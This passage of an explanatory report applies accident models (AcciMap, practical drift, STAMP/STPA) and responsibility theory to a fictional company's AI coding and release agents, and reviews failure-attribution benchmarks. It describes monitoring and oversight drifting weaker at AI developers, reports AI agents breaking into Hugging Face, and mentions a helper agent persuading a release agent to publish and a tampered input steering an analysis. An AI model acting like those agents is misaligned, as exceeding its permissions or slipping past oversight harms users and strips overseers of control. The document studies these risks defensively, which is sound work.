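Svedung and Rasmussen, in *Graphic representation of accident scenarios*, set out a diagram called an AcciMap, which arranges the causes of an accident by level. Rasmussen's example is a truck that crashed and spilled oil into a source of drinking water. An analyst would draw it roughly as follows:

1. Choose a critical event, which here is the loss of control of the dangerous cargo.
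2. Near the bottom, draw the events around it. Another truck blocked the road, the driver was going too fast, the truck went into the ditch, and the tank broke.
3. Below these, add the equipment and surroundings, such as the difficult terrain and a boulder at the roadside.
4. Above them, add the decisions that made these events possible. They include the company's transport schedule, the local budget for road maintenance and the national rules on routes for dangerous goods.
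5. Draw an arrow from each decision or condition to whatever it influenced.
6. For each decision-maker, find out what they were trying to achieve and what they knew about the danger.

An AcciMap of the rounding mistake would show the customer's payment of 33 near the bottom, with the lead agent's plan and the reviewing agent's verdict leading to it. Hutchins's method would trace a similar path, but the AcciMap would also include the manager who set the risk threshold that let a change to payments skip the engineer, and perhaps a director who wanted more releases per week.

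Two analysts may draw different AcciMaps of the same accident. Rasmussen acknowledged that where they stop looking for causes depends on whether they want to understand the accident, punish someone or improve the system. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* says that Rasmussen's model in general builds on a chain of events. An AcciMap does too, whereas its successor, STAMP, starts from who controls what.

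### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

Practice can also drift without pressure to save money. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. A radar aircraft was controlling both flights. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the order listing the day's flights had no details about the helicopters, so the controller didn't tell the fighter pilots about them, and the pilots didn't know that friendly helicopters were in the area.

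Nearly two years of investigations failed to identify a single culprit. Snook's *Friendly Fire* partly attributes the accident to "practical drift", in which people slowly depart from the written procedure. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* contrasts this with Rasmussen's account, in which cost and workload push people towards the boundary. In Snook's account, drift happens because each unit adapts general rules to its own conditions. These adaptations can work well for years if the units have little to do with each other. They become dangerous when the units suddenly have to coordinate and each assumes that the others still follow the written rules.

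For example, the company's rules might require the day shift to announce every payment change and the night shift to check the release log. The day engineers sit together, so they stop announcing small changes. The night engineers think the announcements cover everything, so they stop reading the log. Both habits save time, but when a small, faulty payment change goes out just before the shifts change, the night engineers don't know about it.

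### The same approval rule after 40 weeks

Suppose a written rule requires the engineer to approve every change that the reviewing agent scores above a risk threshold. The coding agents gradually produce more changes, and a manager raises the threshold to keep the engineer's queue at 50 a week. Nights have been quiet, so another manager doesn't replace on-call engineers who leave. If 2% of changes are still faulty, the figures might develop like this:

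| | Week 1 | Week 20 | Week 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level for changes above the threshold | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Changes per week | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Changes the engineer reviews | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Changes nobody reads | 95% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Faulty changes above the threshold | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Faulty changes nobody reads | 8 | 15 | 24 |
| On-call engineers | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Unread faults per on-call engineer | 2 | 5 | 12 |

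Nobody has broken or rewritten the rule, and the engineer still spends 2.5 hours a week on reviews, so she sees no sign in her own work that anything has changed. But each on-call engineer now has to deal with six times as many faults from unread changes. If the release agent has meanwhile gained permission to publish payment changes at night, those faults may also do more damage.

The company could notice this movement by tracking a few indicators. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, suggest several for companies that use coding agents internally:

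- how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covers
- the time from an alert to an intervention
- the number of changes relative to reviewers' capacity, and the quality of a sample of reviews
- the number and age of exceptions to agents' permissions

The release function would also need a history of the risk threshold, the number of faults per on-call engineer, and the share of faults that customers find first. Somebody should look at these together, because each manager in the example would see only part of the table.

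The company should record its limits as well as its measurements. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, defines the margin as the limit minus the measured value, so

change in margin = change in limit − change in measured value

Suppose the company raises its limit on the share of changes that go unread from 96% in week 1 to 98.5% in week 40, while the measured share rises from 95% to 97.5%. The margin is 1 percentage point in both weeks, so a report that gave only the margin would show no drift.

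It also matters whether a system is moving towards a limit or away from it. Krasnovsky ran a demonstration online shop in which software retried failed requests. In two runs, retries made up 16.7% of attempts, against a limit of 50%. The share had just fallen to 16.7% in one run and risen to 16.7% in the other, so only the second was moving towards the limit.

### Drift in AI companies

Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar process, which they call "correlated control drift", at a typical AI developer. Staff delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, permission exceptions accumulate, and review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows. The same pressures affect all these safeguards, so several can weaken together, and a fault that gets past one is then more likely to get past the rest. Monitoring can also become inadequate as soon as a new model replaces the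 one it was designed for. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not observe any company, so their account explains how drift could happen without showing that it has happened.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how this drift could end for teams that use AI. They start by using it for low-risk work such as documentation, then give it more autonomy and less oversight as it proves reliable. Eventually they may not understand their own software well enough to notice when something is wrong, even if the AI is trying to do what they want. The reviewers consider this outcome highly plausible if oversight is not robust.

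Some limits that developers set for themselves have also moved. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's revised framework lets the company justify a deployment by how much risk it adds relative to competitors. Under such a rule, a competitor's risky release could loosen a company's own limit.

Part of the system may also lie outside the organisation's control. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) uses Rasmussen's levels to examine a US government framework for managing AI risk. One of its tests is whether an organisation governs both the sources of risk and the people with authority to correct them. The release function would partly fail this test if another company made its models.

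The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) report in *Deviant Machines* that OpenAI didn't escalate warning signs from late May and resumed its evaluations after a partial fix. Seven weeks passed between the first entry on the agents' message board and the outage. This fits the idea that warnings build up before an accident, but Lemieux and Abouzeid note that one episode can't show that a company repeatedly accepted such warnings as normal. OpenAI now requires staff who respond to an alert to pause any activity they can't clear within 30 minutes, which is the kind of visible boundary Rasmussen recommended.

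### Whether anyone can see the boundary in advance

A serious objection is that nobody knows where the safety boundary is until an organisation crosses it. Cook and Rasmussen themselves say that only accidents give unambiguous information about its position. A supporter of the model can therefore explain any outcome, because they judge whether the organisation crossed the boundary by whether it had an accident.

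Organisations set their own limit some way inside the boundary. When they go past this limit and nothing happens, which Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin", they tend to move it outwards. They usually move it back in after a painful accident.

The evidence for drift comes largely from past accidents. Official inquiries rarely examine organisations that drifted just as far without an accident, so it is hard to know how often drift causes harm. In 2005, Cook and Rasmussen noted that there were few research results on how organisations move within the boundaries. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in all five industries it covered, including aviation and healthcare. They argue that AI developers are drifting too, by analogy with the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and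 Boeing 737 MAX disasters, but acknowledge that these cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure.

Computer simulations can reproduce the drift, but they are weak support because their designers build in the pressures that cause it. Krasnovsky's measurements are more direct evidence, but his limits were administrative, and he hasn't shown that crossing them makes a service fail. A better test would be to record indicators for many teams over a year or two and check whether those indicators predict later incidents.

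The objection matters less when small accidents are common. Rasmussen distinguished two kinds of hazard. Some cause frequent, minor accidents, which an organisation can count to measure its safety. Others cause accidents so rare and severe that the organisation has to predict them by analysis. Faulty changes in the release function are the first kind. The company can count how many reach customers each week, and it can plant faults in a copy of the shop to find out how many the on-call engineers can handle at once. Losing all the payment records is the second kind, and counting overcharged customers wouldn't show how close the company is to that.

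## Hazard analysis of the whole control structure with STAMP and STPA

Some accidents happen when every part of a system works as designed, so an organisation that only asks which parts might fail can miss them. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. Unfolding the legs made the sensors send false touchdown signals. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

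Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a model of accidents that covers such cases. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) calls it STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control over how the parts of a system behave and interact, and a broken part is only one way to lose that control. Leveson meant STAMP to replace accounts built on chains of events, including Rasmussen's.

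Engineers apply STAMP with a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst lists the commands that people and machines in a system can give and works out when each would be dangerous.

### Control loops

STPA uses four terms:

- A **controller** directs something else in order to achieve a goal. It can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
- A **control action** is a command that a controller can give, such as "release this change".
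- **Feedback** is information about the thing under control, such as a crash report.
- A **process model** is the controller's picture of what it controls. In a person, it is usually called a mental model.

Feedback keeps the process model accurate, and the controller uses the model to choose its next command. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator didn't show this, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Stronger pedals would have withstood the excessive braking without correcting its cause, which was the missing feedback.

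A control structure is a diagram of all these loops, with commands going down and feedback coming up. A downward arrow means only that somebody can give a command, not that anyone will obey it. A level of automation describes at most one of these loops, between one person and one machine.

### From losses to a control structure

An STPA analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
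2. Draw the control structure.
3. Find the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out why each might happen, and why a safe command might not be carried out.

A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system can't accept, such as customers losing money. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The company might choose three hazards for the release function:

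- **H1.** The shop charges customers the wrong total.
- **H2.** The shop runs code with a known security hole.
- **H3.** The shop's servers run versions that don't work together.

"The testing agent crashes" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it doesn't belong on this list. An analyst who started from it could overlook other causes.

For the second step, part of the control structure might look like this:

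| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering manager | Reviewing agent | Set the risk threshold | Length of the engineer's queue |
| Reviewing agent | Release agent | Pass or block a change | Release log |
| Approving engineer | Release agent | Approve or hold a change | Release log |
| On-call engineers | Release agent | Pause releases, reverse a change | Release log, complaints |
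| Release agent | Shop's servers | Release or reverse a change | Crash reports |

Leveson and Thomas point out that simply drawing the structure can expose flaws. Here, the manager decides which changes a person reads but gets no feedback about faults in the unread ones. The manager can therefore keep the queue short without learning how much this harms customers. The release agent also takes commands from three different controllers, and the table doesn't specify which takes priority.

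### Four ways to release a change unsafely

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which each control action could cause a hazard. For the release agent's action "release a change", they might be:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent withholds a finished security fix while the shop has the hole | H2 |
| Given | The agent releases a payment change while a rounding fault in it is still open | H1 |
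| Given too early, too late or out of order | The agent releases a change before the tests on its final version end | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent stops a rollout when only half the servers have the new version | H3 |

The last type applies only to actions that take time, such as a rollout to one group of servers after another. If the agent had separate commands to start and stop the rollout, the analyst would record a rollout that ended too soon as a stop command given too early.

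Each entry must describe the true situation, not what the controller believes. "The agent releases a change that it wrongly thinks is tested" mixes the unsafe action with its cause, which belongs in the fourth step. The analyst includes an unsafe action even if a safeguard against it already exists, because the safeguard might not work.

Each entry can be reversed to give a rule for the agent. For example, it must release security fixes promptly, and it must not release a change with an open fault. These two rules conflict if the security fix itself has a rounding fault. The company should decide in advance whether to overcharge some customers for a night or leave the security hole open, or at least who will decide. Choosing level 5 wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the engineer could make either mistake when she approves or refuses the release.

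Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. Even if they are, an analyst can overlook when a familiar command becomes dangerous. Listing the open rounding fault, for example, would have required thinking about how prices work.

### How the release agent comes to believe the wrong thing

The fourth step explains how an unsafe action could happen. Take the release that goes out before the tests on its final version end:

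| Time | Event | The release agent's process model |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | A coding agent submits version A, and the testing agent starts its tests | Not yet tested |
| 14:10 | The reviewing agent requests a small edit, and the coding agent submits version B | Not yet tested |
| 14:20 | The tests on A succeed, and the testing agent logs "tests passed" for the change | Tested |
| 14:21 | The release agent releases version B | Tested |

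If the edit introduced a rounding fault, customers now pay the wrong total. The testing agent reported its result correctly and the release agent followed its rule to wait for a pass, but the log entry records only the change, not the version.

Leveson and Thomas list four reasons why a process model can be wrong, and each needs a different remedy:

| Reason | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback is wrong | The testing agent logs a pass after a failed test | Check the testing agent against known faults |
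| The controller misreads or ignores correct feedback | The release agent applies version A's result to version B | Put a version identifier in every result and compare it before release |
| The feedback arrives late or never | Version B fails its test after the release | Wait for the result |
| The feedback doesn't exist | Nobody tests a change again after a small edit | Test every new version |

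Neither a more accurate testing agent nor a second one that also tested version A would have prevented the release of version B. Adding the second agent would be another case of two checkers sharing a mistake. If the engineer had read and approved version A at 14:05, the company could have recorded the release as level 5, even though no person had seen the released code.

The analyst also looks for correct commands that have no effect. An on-call engineer might send a command to pause a rollout, but it could wait in a queue until the rollout has finished. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers often assume their earlier commands worked. After a rollback, the release agent should therefore check which version each server is running.

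### Two controllers and one aircraft

Several controllers often direct the same process, and Leveson and Thomas treat this as an ordinary form of control structure. If any operator can stop a dangerous operation, nobody has to wait for a chain of command. But each controller may make false assumptions about what the others are doing.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at about 36,000 feet under the direction of an air traffic controller in Zurich. Both also carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend, independently of controllers on the ground. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

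| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews about nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

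The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the investigators' finding that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

BFU found no sign that TCAS had malfunctioned. The people involved had different and incomplete process models. The controller thought the Tupolev's descent had solved the problem and turned his attention to another aircraft. He didn't know about the TCAS instructions because the system didn't send them to the ground. The Tupolev's captain trusted the controller's instruction, which the controller had repeated along with information about the other aircraft. A co-pilot with no assigned duties on that flight twice pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but nobody acted on it. The crew apparently didn't consider that the other aircraft would be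 getting the opposite instruction from TCAS.

The written rules didn't help, because the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction but also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions.

Assigning a level of automation to each cockpit would not have revealed the conflict. Both were at level 4, because TCAS recommended one option and the pilots decided whether to carry it out. Changing the level for one crew would not have settled whether TCAS or the controller had priority.

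Not everything worked as designed, however. BFU found that the controller should have acted at least a minute earlier. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through by phone. STAMP can describe all of this as missing feedback and poor control by management, but an ordinary accident account would include it too. Leveson's analysis of TCAS came after the collision, so it can't show that STPA would have predicted it.

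In October 2002, BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, so that pilots would know which command to follow when the two conflicted. MiGFlug reports that ICAO gave TCAS priority in November 2003. In 2004, BFU also recommended developing a way to send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically, which would correct the controller's process model.

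The release function needs both kinds of remedy. Suppose an on-call engineer reverses a payment change just as the release agent publishes a repair that depends on that change. Each command would make sense alone. The company could give the engineer's reversal priority, but the agent must also receive notice of the reversal before it publishes anything else.

### STPA applied to AI systems

Some researchers have started to use STPA on systems that contain AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to an AI company's internal use of an AI agent and concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss.

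AI models can also do some of the analysis, which makes the tool that runs them worth analysing too. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool in which language models write an STPA analysis, and then applied STPA to the tool itself. They call this meta-STPA. The control structure has five kinds of controller:

| Controller | Job |
|---|---|
| Language model | Writes the losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints |
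| Validators | Programs that check the analysis for errors, such as vague wording |
| Voting system | Compares analyses by different models |
| Export gate | Blocks the finished report from distribution if it contains errors |
| On-call engineer | Can override the gate by giving a written reason |

This is much closer to the release function than an aircraft is. The unsafe situations that Tetteh and colleagues found include emailing a report with unresolved errors, failing to log a call to the model, and letting a tampered description of a system steer the analysis. The voting system could also report total disagreement just because two models had given the same controller different names. Tetteh and colleagues derived eight rules for running the tool from such cases, and connected each rule to the code that enforces it. They also wrote 21 rules for the analyses.

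One test of whether the rules follow from the tool's design was to have models analyse a description of the tool, then search their analyses for signs of each rule. Two strong models together covered all eight rules for running the tool, while a weaker pair covered three. The strong models also covered all eight when they analysed a different tool, an assistant that reviews code and controls which changes enter the codebase.

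This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models had the rules in their instructions. A better test is to give them no rules. The weaker pair then covered an average of 4.7 of the eight over three runs, more than with the full set. The hazards therefore don't seem to come only from the instructions. But the search relied on keywords, and longer analyses tended to match more of them.

Tetteh and colleagues also gave the tool 20 difficult requests meant to provoke mistakes, such as inventing safety standards. The 21 rules for writing analyses raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding the eight rules for running the tool made no significant difference, unsurprisingly, since most of them govern things like logging, which scoring a single answer doesn't test. No safety engineers had independently scored the analyses, so the study doesn't show how they compare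 with expert work.

### Comparisons with older methods

Older methods mostly start from failures. In a fault tree, an analyst works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst considers how each part could fail. Either method could include a crashed testing agent, but an analyst could easily miss the release of version B, since no agent had failed.

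Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison made, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, with much less time and money. Leveson also judged her analysis of TCAS more complete than a high-quality fault tree that the research organisation MITRE produced for the US aviation regulator. These results are encouraging, but they come from people who developed the method. The handbook also gives no counts of the causes each method found, and a longer list isn't necessarily more useful.

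The most concrete figures come from software, where Mylius reports that two Google engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. The defects they found suggested that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would easily justify the work, but this judgement was made in hindsight, and no second team used a different method for comparison.

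### The work involved and who does it

Each control action can be unsafe in four ways, and each of those ways requires considering four kinds of scenario. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. At 15 minutes per scenario, the work would take 80 hours.

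The nine control actions in the table for the release function could produce 144 scenarios, which would take 36 hours to analyze at the same rate. The company could start with "release a change", which would produce at most 16 scenarios and take at most 4 hours, and continue with other actions if the results are useful. It would have to revisit its analysis whenever the function changed.

Language models could do some of the writing. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which at most about half of the models' STPA output was correct. Current models should do better, but someone would still have to check the results.

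The results also depend on the analyst. Tetteh and colleagues had five models analyse the same three systems: an automatic car brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with one model to 183 with another. Their tool creates exactly four entries for each control action, including any that the model marks as not applicable, so these two models identified an average of about 11 and 46 control actions per system. Most of the difference arose when the models drew the control structure, before they considered what could be unsafe. Two human analysts could differ in the same way, so the company should have somebody from each shift check the drawing.

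A stricter procedure might help with the later steps. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, reports that a formal method for building scenarios made the results more rigorous and repeatable, and often caught previously unknown flaws. But the method has more steps and rules and takes longer to teach, so a company may have to choose between repeatable results and a method its engineers have time to learn.

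### Hazards without probabilities

STPA identifies what could go wrong in the worst case, but not how often it will happen. The company can rank hazards by how serious the losses are, but it still won't know whether the wrong version gets released weekly or once in ten years. If it can make only one fix this month, it needs some idea of how often each hazard occurs.

Leveson and Thomas reply that risk calculations usually treat failures as random, an assumption that doesn't fit software or people. As an example of how wrong a precise estimate can be, they cite a manufacturer's calculation that an aircraft battery would release gas from its cells once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. At the calculated rate, two such events in two weeks would be expected only if about 60,000 aircraft had flown continuously.

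That is a good reason to distrust estimates for rare events, but not to ignore frequencies that a company can measure. For example, the company could use the release agent's logs to count how often the agent published a version that differed from the tested one. It could choose which events to count using STPA, and then set priorities for fixes based on the results.

Some practitioners add a score to STPA. Berger's *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, includes optional extensions and lists the "risk priority number" among its topics. Older methods usually calculate this number by multiplying ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. This is convenient, but multiplying ratings has much the same problem as averaging levels of automation.

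### When agents redraw the diagram

A control structure describes who can direct whom at one point in time. Leveson recognised this limit, so when she analysed the public water system in Ontario, Canada, she added simulations of how the system changes over time. Her later book, *Engineering a Safer World*, also has a section on how controls degrade.

Agents can change the control structure much faster than a water authority can. If the reviewing agent is busy, the lead agent might ask a coding agent to review another's work, and that coding agent might start two helpers. By the afternoon, some reviews would come from agents that weren't in the diagram drawn that morning. Nobody could analyse every arrangement beforehand.

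The company can instead keep the few most important links fixed. Its servers could accept releases only from the release agent, and the release agent could accept test results only from the testing agent. The lead agent could then rearrange the other work without giving anyone else the power to publish. A program could also compare each day's messages with the diagram and list any new links, so an analyst has to examine only those.

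The analysis can still become outdated. A new helper that can't publish anything could persuade the release agent to publish a change, and the release log would show only the release agent's command. The log should also record which agent or person asked for each release, and what the release agent believed about the change when it agreed.

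## Responsibility and human control when many hands contribute

A release log that records who asked for each change, and the release agent's assumptions at the time, can show how a fault reached customers, but it doesn't settle who should be held responsible. Four people and five kinds of agent had some connection with the change that caused a customer to be charged 33 instead of 32, and each of the four people could reasonably say somebody else was responsible.

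### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by asking whether they helped cause the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible, which in the fictional company would mean blaming a chief executive who has never heard of the rounding rule. He also rejected holding everybody responsible together, which ignores how much their contributions differed.

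For the rounding mistake, that gives something like this:

| Person | Contribution | What they knew | Duty at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Wrote an ambiguous request | The rounding rule, but not the plan or the code | Request features |
| Engineering manager | Set the threshold that let the change skip review | That some faults get through, but not which | Keep the review queue short |
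| Approving engineer | None | Nothing about this change | Review the changes sent to her |
| On-call engineer | None before the release | Only the complaint | Repair what breaks |

None of the people in this case did anything very wrong. The lead agent's plan contributed more to the fault than any of them did, but few people think software can deserve blame.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel separates responsibility for the past from responsibility for the future in *The Relation Between Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility* (2011). Responsibility for the past includes blame, liability and having to account for what happened. Responsibility for the future is an obligation to make sure something happens. The last column of the table shows that nobody had a duty to make sure customers paid the right total. The company therefore can't fairly blame anyone for neglecting that duty,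 but it can assign the duty now. If the same fault then happens again, the company will have a much better basis for holding someone responsible.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible for harm caused by a machine that learns. People are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, but a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control it well enough. Society then has to either stop using such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

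Matthias's argument still partly applies to an agent built on a fixed language model. Unlike his machines, the agent doesn't learn in use, but its maker also can't list everything it will do.

One reply is that people can foresee that faults will happen without foreseeing each one. The company knows, or could find out, that eight faulty changes get past the reviewing agent every week, and somebody chose to run the function that way. Deborah Johnson similarly argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap exists depends on how people choose to arrange responsibility, not on how complex the technology is. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that our ways of holding someone responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology.

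Others keep the idea of a gap but divide it into several kinds. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes gaps in blame, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The rounding mistake mainly shows a gap in active responsibility, where people don't recognise or can't fulfil their duties to prevent harm.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a way to respond even when nobody is at fault. Whoever sets an agent to work must answer for what it does, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. Answering means explaining the decision to those affected, and it doesn't imply blame. This seems right for the company, but the paper's example has one person and one agent that handles her correspondence. Several people set the agents to work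 in the release function, so the company would still have to decide which of them answers for what.

The view that duties were only badly assigned fits the rounding mistake well, because a sample order would have revealed the mistake and nobody was assigned to request one. The view fits less well when no practical check would have found the fault. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as with many ordinary accidents, but the company can still owe the customer a refund.

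### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approach the problem from the side of control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

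Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The product manager's ambiguous request would have led to the same plan, and the same charge of 33, whichever kind of rounding she wanted. So the release function didn't track her reason, and wouldn't have even if the lead agent had guessed right.

Yet each agent responded to more immediate reasons. The release agent waited for a pass, and the reviewing agent applied its risk threshold. Baum and colleagues draw on a distinction between such proximal reasons and distal ones, which are broader plans and values. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly but fail to follow its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. A function divided among many agents seems especially likely to fail in this way, because each handoff can preserve the next step but lose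 some of the purpose.

Tracking also requires somebody to decide whose reasons count when the product manager and an on-call engineer want different things.

The function also narrowly fails the tracing condition. The product manager knows the rounding rule but probably not how the lead agent interprets requests. The approving engineer understands the agents, but she reasonably thinks she answers only for the 50 changes she receives. The engineering manager might accept responsibility for the threshold but gets no information about faults in unread changes. Together, people in the company have most of the necessary understanding, but the condition requires one person to have it. A weekly count of faults in unread changes would bring the engineering manager much closer to meeting it.

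Raising the human's share of the work wouldn't be enough, because if the engineer had approved this change at level 5, she would have read code that did exactly what the plan required.

Baum and colleagues doubt that people can keep control by watching agents act, because stopping each action defeats the purpose of an agent and reviewing the overall pattern comes too late. They want people to set rules and escalation conditions beforehand, inspect the results, and revise the rules. One such rule is to require a sample order before each payment change, which improves tracking directly and doesn't depend on anyone watching 1,000 changes.

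### The moral crumple zone

If the company satisfies the tracing condition only on paper, the person it names may take the blame for things they couldn't control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human operator.

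Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, but a control panel light showed only whether a signal had gone to the valve, so the operators thought it had closed. On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in a situation they had rarely practised. Public accounts of both accidents put much of the blame on the operators.

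The idea is a reason to compare the blame operators receive with the control they had. It doesn't excuse them, since operators in such cases may also make real mistakes, as the Air France crew did. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) provides some experimental support for the worry. People read short descriptions of crashes in cars where a human and a machine shared control, and they blamed the machine less when both had made a mistake. Coworkers who know the work may judge differently.

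The approving engineer is an obvious candidate for a crumple zone. Once she falls behind at level 6, her vetoes come too late, but the log would still show that she had a veto window for each change and didn't use it. A manager who read only the log could easily conclude that she had decided to allow hundreds of changes that she hadn't reviewed in time.

### Which agent caused the failure

Investigators could avoid blaming the nearest human if they could reliably find the step where things went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first major test of whether AI can find that step. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

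A step is a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest is the decisive error. In 2025, the best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for the failure and 14.2% in identifying the decisive step.

Later results are considerably better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked newer models to find the error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a method called EMFA on the older GPT-4o. It starts from the wrong answer and works back through the steps that contributed to it. It then has the model judge which of up to four candidates would have rescued the run if corrected. These are the percentages correct on Who&When,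 where the short runs average about 9 steps and the long ones 29:

| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Best newer model, asked directly | 66.7 | 52.4 | 82.1 | 39.3 |
| EMFA | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |

The second row combines the best scores of different models. Its percentages are consistent with a test on only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, in which case 39.3% would be 11 of the long runs, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Still, the improvement since 2025 is probably real. At 50% accuracy, a tool that examined the company's eight escaped faults each week would name the wrong step for four of them. Its results would be useful for deciding where to look first, but a poor basis for disciplining anyone.

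Better records also make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures, recording everything each agent received as well as what it produced. With only the outputs and no description of the system, one method found the right step 17% of the time. The complete record raised this to 30%, and letting the method rerun parts of the work raised it to 33%. A company that keeps only its agents' final messages therefore discards much of the evidence.

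#### One fault and several culprits

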